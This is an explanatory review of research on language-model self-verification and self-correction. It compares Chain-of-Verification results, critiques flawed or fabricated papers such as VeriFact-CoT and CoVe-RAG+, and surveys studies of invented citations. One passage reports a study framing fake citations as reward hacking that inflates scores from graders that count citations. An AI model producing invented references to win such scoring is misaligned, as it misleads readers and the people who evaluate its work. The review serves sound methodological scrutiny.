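| Final writer | Birthplaces, precision | QAMParI, precision | QAMParI, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no verified claims | 19.4% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
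| Hermes 3 8B | 53.4% | 9.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% | 11.6% | 21.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 80.3% | 16.8% | 25.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 83.7% | 27.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 14.2% | 26.8% |
| PIC-LM 8B | 86.0% | 25.5% | 25.6% |

The recall figures count at most five correct answers per question.

The experiment can't show how much of the rise from 19.4% to 86.0% comes from self-verification. The 19.4% is the score of an 8B model answering alone, while in the other rows a model almost nine times its size supplied and checked the claims. The larger model presumably knows more birthplaces. Llama 3.3 70B reaches 84.7% in the only row where one model does everything, but the paper gives no score for that model's unchecked draft.

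The comparison does show that the final rewriting stage matters a great deal. The models below the first row all received the same verified claims, but their precision on birthplaces ranged from 53.4% to 86.0%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9%, and PIC-LM, the same model with further training, scored 20 points higher. The weaker models must have added claims of their own or distorted the ones they received. So even when a self-check verifies claims correctly, the final answer can be poor if the rewriting model doesn't keep to the results. The differences among the top three models are too small to mean much, since each score has a margin of error of about four points.

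Even the best birthplace scores call for some caution. He and colleagues searched Google for evidence on every claim in the final text, so a true remark about a politician's career also counts towards precision. The Wikidata test counted only the listed names, so its 0.36 isn't directly comparable with 86.0%. The birthplace test also has no recall figure, so an answer consisting of one correct name could score 100%.

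The researchers also excluded questions for which no claim passed the check, leaving 252 on the birthplace task. They combined ten occupations with 29 cities, which would make 290 questions if they used every pair. If so, the chain would have returned nothing for about one question in eight. Users would want to know this rate, even though an empty answer is better than a false one.

The same chain can do badly on harder questions, such as those in QAMParI. When Llama 3.3 70B ran every step, only 14.2% of its final answers were correct, even though it answered each verification question five times and took the majority answer. Ministral had almost twice the precision but about half the recall. Given the same claims, PIC-LM came closest to combining the higher precision with the higher recall.

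### Independent tests on newer models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest independent test. It compared self-correction methods on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Three of its question sets depend at least partly on knowledge. HotpotQA's questions combine facts from more than one article, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The figures are averages over the models.

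| Question set | First answers | After Chain-of-Verification | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.0% | +2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 78.5% | −1.4 |
| GPQA | 18.6% | 37.4% | +18.9 |

The first two changes are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. HotpotQA has versions with and without supporting articles, so the result is evidence about recall from memory only if the models received none.

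The GPQA gain is large but hard to interpret. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, which is higher than the models' first answers scored. Something other than missing knowledge must have lowered the baseline. The prompts required a fixed format for the final answer, and wrongly formatted answers may partly explain the low score. If so, some of the gain would come from a second chance to format the answer correctly. The paper's text also gives the improvement as 23.24%, which doesn't match its table.

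The implementation may not have been a good test of factored checking either. For mathematics problems, Tie and colleagues list one model call per problem for Chain-of-Verification and an average of 2,019 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 791 for a plain answer. In a single call, the model can still see its draft while it answers its verification questions. If they ran the other tests in the same way, their results apply to something like the joint variant, the weakest in the original experiments.

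Tie and colleagues also counted how often the method corrected and spoiled answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA it corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Claude's first answers were already 88.3% correct, so there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. At these rates, for every 1,000 questions, the method would correct 61 of the 117 wrong answers and spoil 59 of the 883 right ones, raising accuracy by about 0.2 points.

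On GPQA, the method corrected a smaller share of Claude's errors (31.6%) and spoiled a slightly larger share of its right answers (8.1%). But Claude's initial score was only 32.3%, so out of 1,000 questions, the method would correct about 214 answers and spoil 26, for a gain of almost 19 points. The gain on GPQA is much larger because there were more errors to correct, not because the checking was better.

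The results for DeepSeek-V3 are similar. It scored 89.3% on HotpotQA before any correction, and methods that used no outside information changed its scores little on most tasks. Tie and colleagues suggest that its training already provides much of the benefit of self-correction. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably have even less room to improve on questions of this difficulty.

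Other recent papers use Chain-of-Verification but do not measure closed-book accuracy. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) examines the method's effect on creativity. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) applies the factored variant to mathematics, with two to four verification questions per problem. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) comes closer, because in one version of its test the model answers verification questions from its own knowledge, and in another it uses Bing search. But the task is to correct summaries of news articles, not to answer general-knowledge questions from memory.

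A method's name can also be misleading. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025) reports on "self-verification", but its checking prompt includes the correct answer.

### Medicine and law

Closed-book tests are especially scarce in medicine and law, where false statements can do the most harm. Recent work in both fields usually gives the checker documents to consult. That makes sense in practice, but the effect of checking from memory remains largely unmeasured.

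In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 write answers and GPT-4.1-mini check the claims against retrieved guidelines. They report that checking and revising cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold. But when they audited all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on its first pass, only 45% to 51% were real hallucinations, depending on how the system retrieved the guidelines. A single run also found only 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. A checker working from memory could easily make more mistakes than this one, which had the relevant guidelines.

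Two recent legal benchmarks measure how well models detect errors, but not whether rewriting improves an answer. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives models the court opinions they need to check each claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests an agentic system, which can take several steps to verify a citation, on 1,300 legal brief excerpts with planted errors. The best model had an F1 score of 68.8%, and misrepresentations of what a case says were the hardest errors to find.

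*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rewriting stage. One copy of a model drafts a legal answer from retrieved passages, and another checks each claim against its cited passage without seeing the first copy's reasoning. On a sample of 148 claims, the checker agreed fairly well with two annotators who had legal training. It found 88% of the poorly supported claims, and 80% of the claims it flagged were poorly supported.

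Rewriting made the answers worse when Qian and colleagues tested it. Their system normally accepts any draft with the right structure, whatever the claim check finds. It accepted 98.6% of drafts on the first round, and none of the others became acceptable after rewriting. When the researchers instead required a strict score on the claim check, almost every question triggered rewrites, and the share of answers with the right conclusion and only traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. They attribute the system's lead over its competitors to the drafting instructions and the acceptance rule, and no accuracy gain to the checking. The checker was still good enough to show a lawyer which claims needed attention.

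## Which published results and citations cannot be relied on?

Two papers report large gains from self-verification prompting, but their figures can't count as evidence. García and colleagues describe their own results as fabricated. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) reports three FActScores that exactly match the 2023 Chain-of-Verification results, although the systems and data are supposed to be different. Citations that a model writes from memory are also unreliable, because many refer to works that don't exist.

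### VeriFact-CoT

García and colleagues released their method, VeriFact-CoT, as a preprint in September 2025. It uses only prompts and has four stages:

1. The model reasons step by step and gives a first answer.
2. It picks out the factual claims in its reasoning and answer, and writes a query to test each one.
3. It answers the queries from memory and names a plausible source for each answer. The paper calls this simulated verification.
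4. It rewrites the reasoning and the answer, making corrections and adding the citations.

The paper illustrates this with a request to explain, with sources, the cause of the War of the Spanish Succession. The first answer explains that Charles II of Spain named a French prince as his heir, which threatened to unite the two countries. Asked when Charles died, the model answers 1 November 1700 and cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. For the terms of the will, it cites a book by John A. Lynn. The rewritten answer adds the date and the will's condition that the two crowns stay separate. The first answer had no factual error to correct, so the example only shows the model adding detail. The rewritten answer also has no citations, although the commentary describes them as embedded in the text.

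The introduction contains the phrase "Our fabricated experimental results demonstrate", followed by a claim that the method is superior. It doesn't exempt any experiment, so none of the results are evidence that the method works. This includes the ablation, which removes one stage at a time to estimate what each contributes, as well as the human ratings and the comparison across models. It also includes the headline figures, which can still be used to identify the paper: a rise in accuracy from 72% to 83% on complex factual questions and a fall in the hallucination rate from 25% to 12%.

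The wording doesn't show how the figures came about. The preprint has only one version, dated 6 September 2025, and appears not to have been corrected or withdrawn.

The abstract claims a significant improvement in accuracy and does not mention fabrication. At least one online list of AI papers repeats García and colleagues' results as "Evaluation Highlights" and rates the work 7 out of 10, also without using the word "fabricated". Anyone who relies on either one would take the results as real.

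### Citations without sources

VeriFact-CoT's design would be flawed even if its results were genuine. The model draws its citations, which may include hypothetical web addresses, from the same memory as its claims, so they make a claim look checked without adding evidence. A cited source may exist and even support the claim, as a famous book might, but the method has no step for testing this.

García and colleagues acknowledge that the third stage can fabricate sources "in rare instances", but they have no usable measurement to support "rare". Tests of other models suggest that invented references are common.

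*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without web search could supply a reference removed from each of 69 biomedical passages. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title given matched no paper in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses had every detail right. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current error rates may be lower.

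Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented. Abstaining is still better than guessing confidently every time, but VeriFact-CoT's instruction to name a source for each claim discourages it.

Even references to real papers often contained errors. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as verifiable if its title and at least one identifier, such as a DOI, led to the same real paper. Among these, 97.1% had the right journal but only 51.7% had the right authors. In the incorrect author lists, the first name was typically right and the others were made up. Some other responses combined a real title with an identifier for an unrelated paper. One gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics.

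The rate of invalid references depends heavily on the task. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science and found that between 14.2% and 94.9% were invalid, depending on the model. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate, but in the test by Topaz and colleagues it produced a verifiable reference only 45.4% of the time. Finding a source for a particular claim is harder than listing papers in a field, because the model may have to recall an obscure paper instead of choosing famous ones. VeriFact-CoT gives models this harder task.

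The rates also depend on how strictly researchers match references to real papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that ten models invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. These figures count borderline matches as invented. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, it judged 71 to be real. Counting borderline matches as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%, which is probably closer to the truth, although the paper's abstract gives only the higher range.

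### Asking for sources can create false ones

In a control test, Naser asked the ten models questions on the same topics without requesting references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation so, at least in this test, the models invented references only when asked for them.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured how asking for citations affects the share of answers with a bad citation, meaning one that refers to no real work or doesn't support its claim. The study tested open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on 900 questions about law, medicine and other research. One prompt contained only the question, while another also asked for at least two academic citations. In models with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, the request raised the estimated share from 34.2% to 73.7%.

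Prompting for an equally long answer without mentioning sources led to much less fabrication, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The exact size of the increase is less certain, because the planned analysis gave a smaller rise, from 31.7% to 57.2%, before Naboulsi corrected a problem in the checking procedure. The study didn't test closed models, such as Claude or GPT.

Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number, but not on whether the works existed. The program scored answers from post-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Simulated sources are dangerous in practice because a reader or program that counts citations without opening them will rate the answer with more citations higher, even if they are false.

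Models can also invent web addresses, even when they can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses cited by ten models and research agents. It counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were hallucinated, though a few of these may have been real pages that the archive missed. A model writing addresses from memory would presumably do worse. Even when an address works, the page may not support the claim.

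### Can a model check its own references?

Asking a model whether a reference is real doesn't seem to help. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them valid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the models had online search. They accepted 30% of the valid references and rejected 46% of the invalid ones. If these figures are right, keeping only the accepted references would reduce the valid share from 50% to about 36%.

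A score that far below chance is odd and may partly reflect the test's design. The invalid references were also hard to catch, since authors and reviewers had already missed all of them in published papers. Still, the result gives no reason to trust a model when it approves its own references.

Repeating the original request works better for identifying invented references. Naser found that 88.9% of references a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. This would make sense if a model reproduces real references consistently but generates different false ones each time. Repetition can't show, however, that a real paper supports the claim it is cited for.

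### Invented references in published work

Some invented references have reached print. In an audit of biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues found an article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and found at least one invalid reference in 604 of them (1.07%). The rate was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. AI can't be responsible for every case, because some of these papers came out before chatbots were in wide use.

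The problem extends beyond academic papers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province about a shortage of nurses and doctors. The report allegedly cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. None of these cases is known to involve self-verification prompting, but they show that authors and reviewers can miss fake references that look genuine. VeriFact-CoT would produce more genuine-looking references.

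### The CoVe-RAG+ table

Joseph describes CoVe-RAG+, a system that combines Chain-of-Verification with document retrieval for engineering tasks such as checking a design against industry standards. It drafts an answer from retrieved documents, writes a question about each claim and answers those questions from the documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, it retrieves more documents and tries again. Joseph first published the paper at a mechanical engineering conference in August 2025.

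The paper compares CoVe-RAG+ with two simpler systems. The FActScores it reports for the three systems also appear in the 2023 paper by Dhuliawala and colleagues, in the same order but for different methods.

| FActScore | Method in the 2023 paper | Method in the CoVe-RAG+ paper |
|---|---|---|
| 55.9 | Draft, with no checking | Chain-of-Verification |
| 60.8 | Chain-of-Verification, joint variant | Retrieval alone |
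| 71.4 | Chain-of-Verification, factor+revise variant | CoVe-RAG+ |

The two experiments should be measuring different things. Dhuliawala and colleagues scored biographies written by Llama 65B. Joseph reports using engineering datasets and two models fine-tuned for engineering, Mistral 7B and "LLaMA 2 65B". Meta released Llama 2 in 7B, 13B and 70B sizes, and 65B was the largest size of the original Llama. The table doesn't show which model produced the scores.

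In the conclusion, Joseph claims a 28% improvement in precision, but precision in the table rises from 0.36 to 0.48, an increase of 33%. The 28% figure fits the rise in FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4, for which Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the same percentage. All six of Joseph's precision and recall values also appear in the 2023 tables. That overlap means less, because the values are scattered across different tasks and measures, and two-digit decimals often coincide.

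Joseph cites the 2023 paper as the source of Chain-of-Verification but doesn't mention that the scores match. The match alone doesn't show how it arose, but without an explanation, readers can't treat the table as independent evidence that CoVe-RAG+ works or as a replication of the 2023 results.

The paper also reports that five engineers reviewed a sample of 100 answers and rated the factual accuracy of CoVe-RAG+ at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for Chain-of-Verification. These ratings don't match any of the 2023 figures, but the paper doesn't include the questions or answers, so readers can't check them. Other studies are better evidence on whether adding documents helps.

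### What a reader can check

Searching the full text for words such as "fabricated", "simulated" and "hypothetical" helps because the abstract may leave them out. Comparing the percentages in the text with those in the tables takes a few minutes and would reveal the mismatch in Joseph's precision claim. Searching for an unusual set of scores can show whether they have appeared before.

It also helps to check whether a paper gives the exact model version. VeriFact-CoT's model comparison lists "GPT-4" and "Llama 3", but each name covers several models. Naboulsi gives an identifier for the exact copy of each open model, so other researchers can download the same one.

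A paper should also report how many test questions it used. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on separate sets of 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so the gain could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions per set, the margin is about four points. Dhuliawala and colleagues report the number of questions for their list and short-answer tasks, but Joseph reports only dataset sizes, such as 45,000 entities.

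When prompts are published, readers can see what the model had to do. Dhuliawala and colleagues print their templates, so readers can tell that the cross-check presents the model's own answer as coming from another source. Naboulsi also fixed the questions and predictions before running any model, and reports that the results didn't support the prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure but real works.

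The model's outputs are the most useful thing to publish, but researchers can have good reasons to withhold them. Topaz and colleagues plan to release their prompts, model versions and scoring program, but not the complete outputs, because those could identify published papers with false references. Naser released the citation data, so readers can apply the looser matching rule themselves. When a paper's outputs include citations, a reader can look up ten at random. If a third of the citations were invented, the chance that all ten were real would be less than 2%.

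## When does self-checking fail, and do simpler methods do as well?

Asking a model to review a whole answer often makes it worse. Self-checking has worked best on answers that split into parts, such as lists, where the model can check one item at a time. Writing several drafts and keeping the claims they share may work at least as well, but researchers don't seem to have compared the two methods on factual text with equal compute.

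### The case against intrinsic self-correction

Intrinsic self-correction means a model improves its own answer without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having a model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again with the review in the prompt. The model could repeat the last two steps once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

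| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Commonsense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA, closed-book | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Commonsense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA, closed-book | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
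| Llama 2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Commonsense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No score after self-checking was higher than the first answer's. Scores fell most on the commonsense test, which is multiple-choice. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test's wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them.

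HotpotQA is the only one of these tests that mainly needs recalled facts, but it provides the weakest evidence. The set had 100 questions, so GPT-4's final drop amounts to six answers. Because the set was so small, Huang and colleagues left it out of their analysis of why answers changed.

The experiment also differs from factored checking because the model could see its first answer while reviewing it, and it judged the answer as a whole instead of answering narrow questions. The results are therefore strong evidence against open-ended review by 2023 models, particularly in reasoning, but the experiment didn't directly test Chain-of-Verification.

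### Where the earlier gains came from

Several earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of the methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When they used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the commonsense test and GPT-4's from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA. The rule prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, picking another option at random after each wrong answer can also raise the score.

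Other gains came from a poor first prompt. One task in Self-Refine was to write a sentence using all the words on a list. With the original prompts, Huang and colleagues saw the score rise from 53.0 to 61.1 after self-correction, which took seven model calls. But the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

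Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work published up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They call a test fair only if the first answer is the best the model can produce with the information available to the check. They found two problems that recur across the field. Some tests, including those of two well-known methods, used the true answers. Others started from weaker first answers than the model could have given. A study of rewriting harmful answers never asked for a harmless answer in its first prompt, and the test of Self-Refine was unfair partly because some worked examples for its first answers had the wrong labels.

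Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions. They attribute the difficulty to feedback, since models can usually fix an answer when given reliable feedback on what is wrong but struggle to produce that feedback themselves.

A newer experiment supports this for reasoning. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. On average, a single self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. After correction, the models had changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

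The researchers also ran the check nine times per answer. Requiring a majority to find an error changed little. Requiring all nine to agree cut the false alarm rate to about 5%, but the detection rate fell to 35%. The models still made 6.0% of right answers wrong, while fixing 3.5% of wrong ones. So repeating the check changed how strict it was but did little to improve its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

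### The exception for answers that split into parts

In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering, and give Chain-of-Verification as an example. Recalling one politician's birthplace is easier than listing politicians born in a city, and the model can repeat that check for every name. They call such tasks "one of the few groups" with this property, and add that many real-world tasks don't have it.

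The original experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test. The same model did every step, it had no access to the true answers, and the draft and the check used the same worked examples. But the template for the draft contains only example queries and answers, with no instruction to leave out names the model is unsure of. Adding that instruction might have removed some of the errors without any extra steps.

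The exception requires that the parts be separable and that each be easier to check than to produce. Lists like this one meet both conditions. A biography has separable claims, but answering "In what year was she born?" takes the same knowledge that the draft required. The only advantage is that the model now handles that fact separately from the rest of the draft, which for small models could correct at most about a quarter of facts in the tests described earlier. An explanation or a proof often fails the first condition too, since a later step can be wrong just because an earlier one was.

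Results are mixed on tasks other than lists. In the 2023 experiments, factored checking raised the FActScore of biographies by 7.8 points, and adding an explicit cross-check roughly doubled the gain. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports much smaller gains from Chain-of-Verification on the same kind of biography. The share of correct facts rose from 53.2% to 54.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 63.1% to 64.0% for the 70B version, and neither change was statistically significant.

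The biographies also became shorter. Multiplying the scores by the number of facts suggests that the 7B model's biographies lost about 40% of their supported facts and 44% of their unsupported ones. The 70B model's biographies lost about 16% and 20%. Because the two rates were so close for each model, the check mainly shortened the text.

Wang and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification on 1,000 trivia questions, letting the models add explanations to their answers. It lowered the share of correct facts from 57.4% to 53.7% for the smaller model and from 65.1% to 58.9% for the larger one. The share of responses containing the right final answer changed by about one percentage point, rising for one model and falling for the other.

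Implementation may explain the difference from the 2023 results. Wang and colleagues describe answering the questions independently and then going straight to the rewrite, so they probably left out the explicit cross-check that had helped most. They also used chat models instead of a base model with worked examples, and were testing a rival method of their own. The exception is therefore well supported for lists, uncertain for biographies, and so far unsupported for short explanations.

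### Finding an error and fixing it

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separately tested whether models can detect that an answer is wrong, locate the first mistake and correct it. Three models attempted 500 of the harder problems from a standard school mathematics set, and Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions.

| Model | Problems solved | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Errors corrected with a location hint |
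|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |

The two weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly slips in calculation, while DeepSeek's more often came from misreading the problem or faulty reasoning. The models labelled their own errors, though, so this breakdown isn't very reliable.

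The main result is also uncertain. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which overlaps with the intervals for the other two models. Even if the pattern is real, it is no reason to prefer a weaker model, because after one round of correction DeepSeek would have 25 errors left and GPT-3.5 would have 123, not counting any right answers they changed to wrong ones.

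Li tested only wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure how often the models flag correct ones. GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate could mean that it is good at finding errors or that it calls most solutions wrong. The models generated their own hints about where the errors were. Li reports that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected more errors with them.

Claude's results are the most relevant to self-verification prompting. When asked for a verdict, it identified only 10% of its errors, but it corrected 29% when asked to check its work and give a corrected solution. A new attempt can evidently fix a mistake that the model wouldn't have identified. This somewhat supports verification questions that ask for the fact again rather than for a verdict on the claim. But the experiment tested arithmetic, where working through the steps again can produce an answer that memory alone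 can't.

Models trained to think before answering already do a lot of checking. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in four open models' mathematical reasoning and found that roughly 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. When they suppressed rechecks of a kind that had rarely found errors, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens and kept about the same accuracy. This is better evidence of unnecessary checking than the share of confirmations, because even a perfect check will mostly confirm a solution that is mostly right. A separate checking prompt may add little for a model that already checks this much, although the study didn't measure the effect on recalled facts.

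### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a checking prompt can affect accuracy more than whether the model checks at all. After one review, GPT-4 Turbo's score on Huang and colleagues' commonsense test fell from 84.0% to 81.5% with two of their prompts and to 74.5% with a third. In the third, they told the model to decide whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems.

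In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how wording affects self-checking in models that answer questions about images. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, five prompts that asked directly whether its answer was right. They also had it write and answer one, two or three questions of its own before judging its answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it answered again. The table shows final accuracy as a percentage.

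| Check | General images | Science | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 79.8 | 52.8 |
| Direct prompts, worst to best | 47.2–52.4 | 81.6–82.2 | 55.0–57.0 |
| One self-written question | 51.7 | 81.4 | 53.7 |
| Two self-written questions | 50.6 | 80.9 | 52.1 |
| Three self-written questions | 50.2 | 80.6 | 51.4 |

None of the direct prompts was best on all three tests. Accuracy fell with each extra question, and on tables, asking two or three questions was less accurate than not checking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra questions can distract the model from the original question or introduce new mistakes.

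This doesn't mean that long answers need fewer verification questions. Here, all the questions led to one verdict on one short answer, so a mistake in any of them could make that verdict wrong. In a biography, each question tests a different claim, so dropping a question leaves its claim unchecked. The model here could also look at the image again, which gave it evidence that a closed-book check lacks.

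The paper reports identical scores for the untrained models and for versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, for all three models on all five benchmarks. Two different set-ups would almost never match on every score, so one set may be mislabeled. This makes the comparison between checking and not checking less certain than the comparison between prompts.

### What the chain costs

Factor+revise is the most expensive variant that Dhuliawala and colleagues tested. If one call plans all the questions, a draft with *n* claims needs two calls per claim, plus one each for the draft, the plan and the rewrite:

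calls = 2*n* + 3

With 20 claims, that is 43 calls, or more if the model plans one sentence at a time, as it did for the biographies. The factored variant has no separate cross-checks, so it needs *n* + 3 calls, or 23. However many claims there are, the two-step variant needs four calls and the joint variant needs three.

The answers can be generated in parallel, and so can the cross-checks, so the user waits for five steps in sequence rather than 43 calls.

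The number of calls also overstates the computation required, because most calls produce only a few words. Suppose the draft and the rewrite are 300 tokens each, and the draft contains 20 claims. If each claim with its question takes 35 tokens, and each answer and each cross-check takes 30, the whole chain generates 300 + 700 + 600 + 600 + 300 = 2,500 tokens, about as many as eight drafts. The real figure is higher if reading the worked examples in every prompt takes a lot of computation. A fair comparison would therefore allow the alternative method perhaps 8 to 15 drafts, not 43.

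### Keeping the claims that drafts share

One way to use that budget is to write several drafts and trust the claims that recur. SelfCheckGPT also checks whether claims recur across samples, but only to find errors in a single draft.

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, built a new answer from points that recurred across drafts. They sampled 50 drafts, split them into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They dropped the small groups, took one sentence from each remaining group and had the model merge these into a final text. A small separate program does the grouping, so the language model only writes the drafts and the merged answer. They count this as two calls, but the first call generates all 50 drafts.

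They tested the method on ambiguous questions that each have several correct short answers. The share of these answers that appeared in the text rose from 37.1% to 44.1% with ChatGPT and from 28.7% to 38.8% with Llama 2 70B. Using the same agreement only to delete sentences from one draft slightly lowered the share for both models. The gain therefore came from adding facts found in other drafts. A self-check of one draft can add those facts only if its questions happen to elicit them.

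The final texts were about twice as long as a single draft, and this measure doesn't penalise false statements. It also can't show whether agreement is a good test of truth. When the researchers checked each group against Wikipedia instead of counting its size, the shares were 45.0% and 39.3%, hardly any better. They considered having the model evaluate every claim, but this was too expensive and had worked less well than agreement in early trials. They didn't compare their method with Chain-of-Verification.

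Wang and colleagues did make that comparison. Their method, self-endorsement, samples ten drafts and splits each into facts. For every fact, the model reads the other nine drafts and decides whether each one supports it. The model then writes a new answer from the facts with the most support. The table gives the results for biographies. Its counts are calculated from the scores and the average number of facts.

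| Model and method | Correct facts | Supported, per biography | Unsupported, per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, draft | 53.2% | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chain-of-Verification | 54.8% | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, self-endorsement | 67.7% | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, draft | 63.1% | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, Chain-of-Verification | 64.0% | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, self-endorsement | 73.1% | 13.4 | 4.9 |

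Self-endorsement removed a third or more of the unsupported facts and slightly increased the number of supported ones, whereas Chain-of-Verification removed both supported and unsupported facts. On the trivia questions, self-endorsement raised the share of correct facts by about seven points, but Chain-of-Verification lowered it.

Like a self-check, though, agreement between drafts can miss errors that the model repeats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes voting as a weak verifier because many samples can share a misconception. Wang and colleagues saw this happen, especially with the 7B model, where some incorrect facts received high support. Sampling also doesn't reverse or narrow the question, so it may miss facts that a well-chosen verification question would bring out. The two approaches can be combined, as in the chain by He and colleagues, which takes a majority vote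 on each verification question.

### Deleting the least certain claims

Scoring every claim in one draft and deleting those below a cut-off takes less compute, but the cut-off is hard to choose. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to guarantee an error rate.

Suppose a user wants at least 80% of answers to contain no false claims, and people have labelled the claims in 99 earlier answers. For each of these answers, the method finds the lowest cut-off at and above which only true claims remain. It sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 80th. If the next question is of the same kind, its safe cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the 80th has an 80% chance of being strict enough. In general, with *n* labelled answers and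 an allowed error rate *α*, the method uses the cut-off at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4, using a score closely related to SelfCheckGPT's. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 30% to 80%, and the share of correct answers to short factual questions rose from 78% to 93%. The answers kept most of their claims. These percentages aren't comparable with a FActScore, because here one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong.

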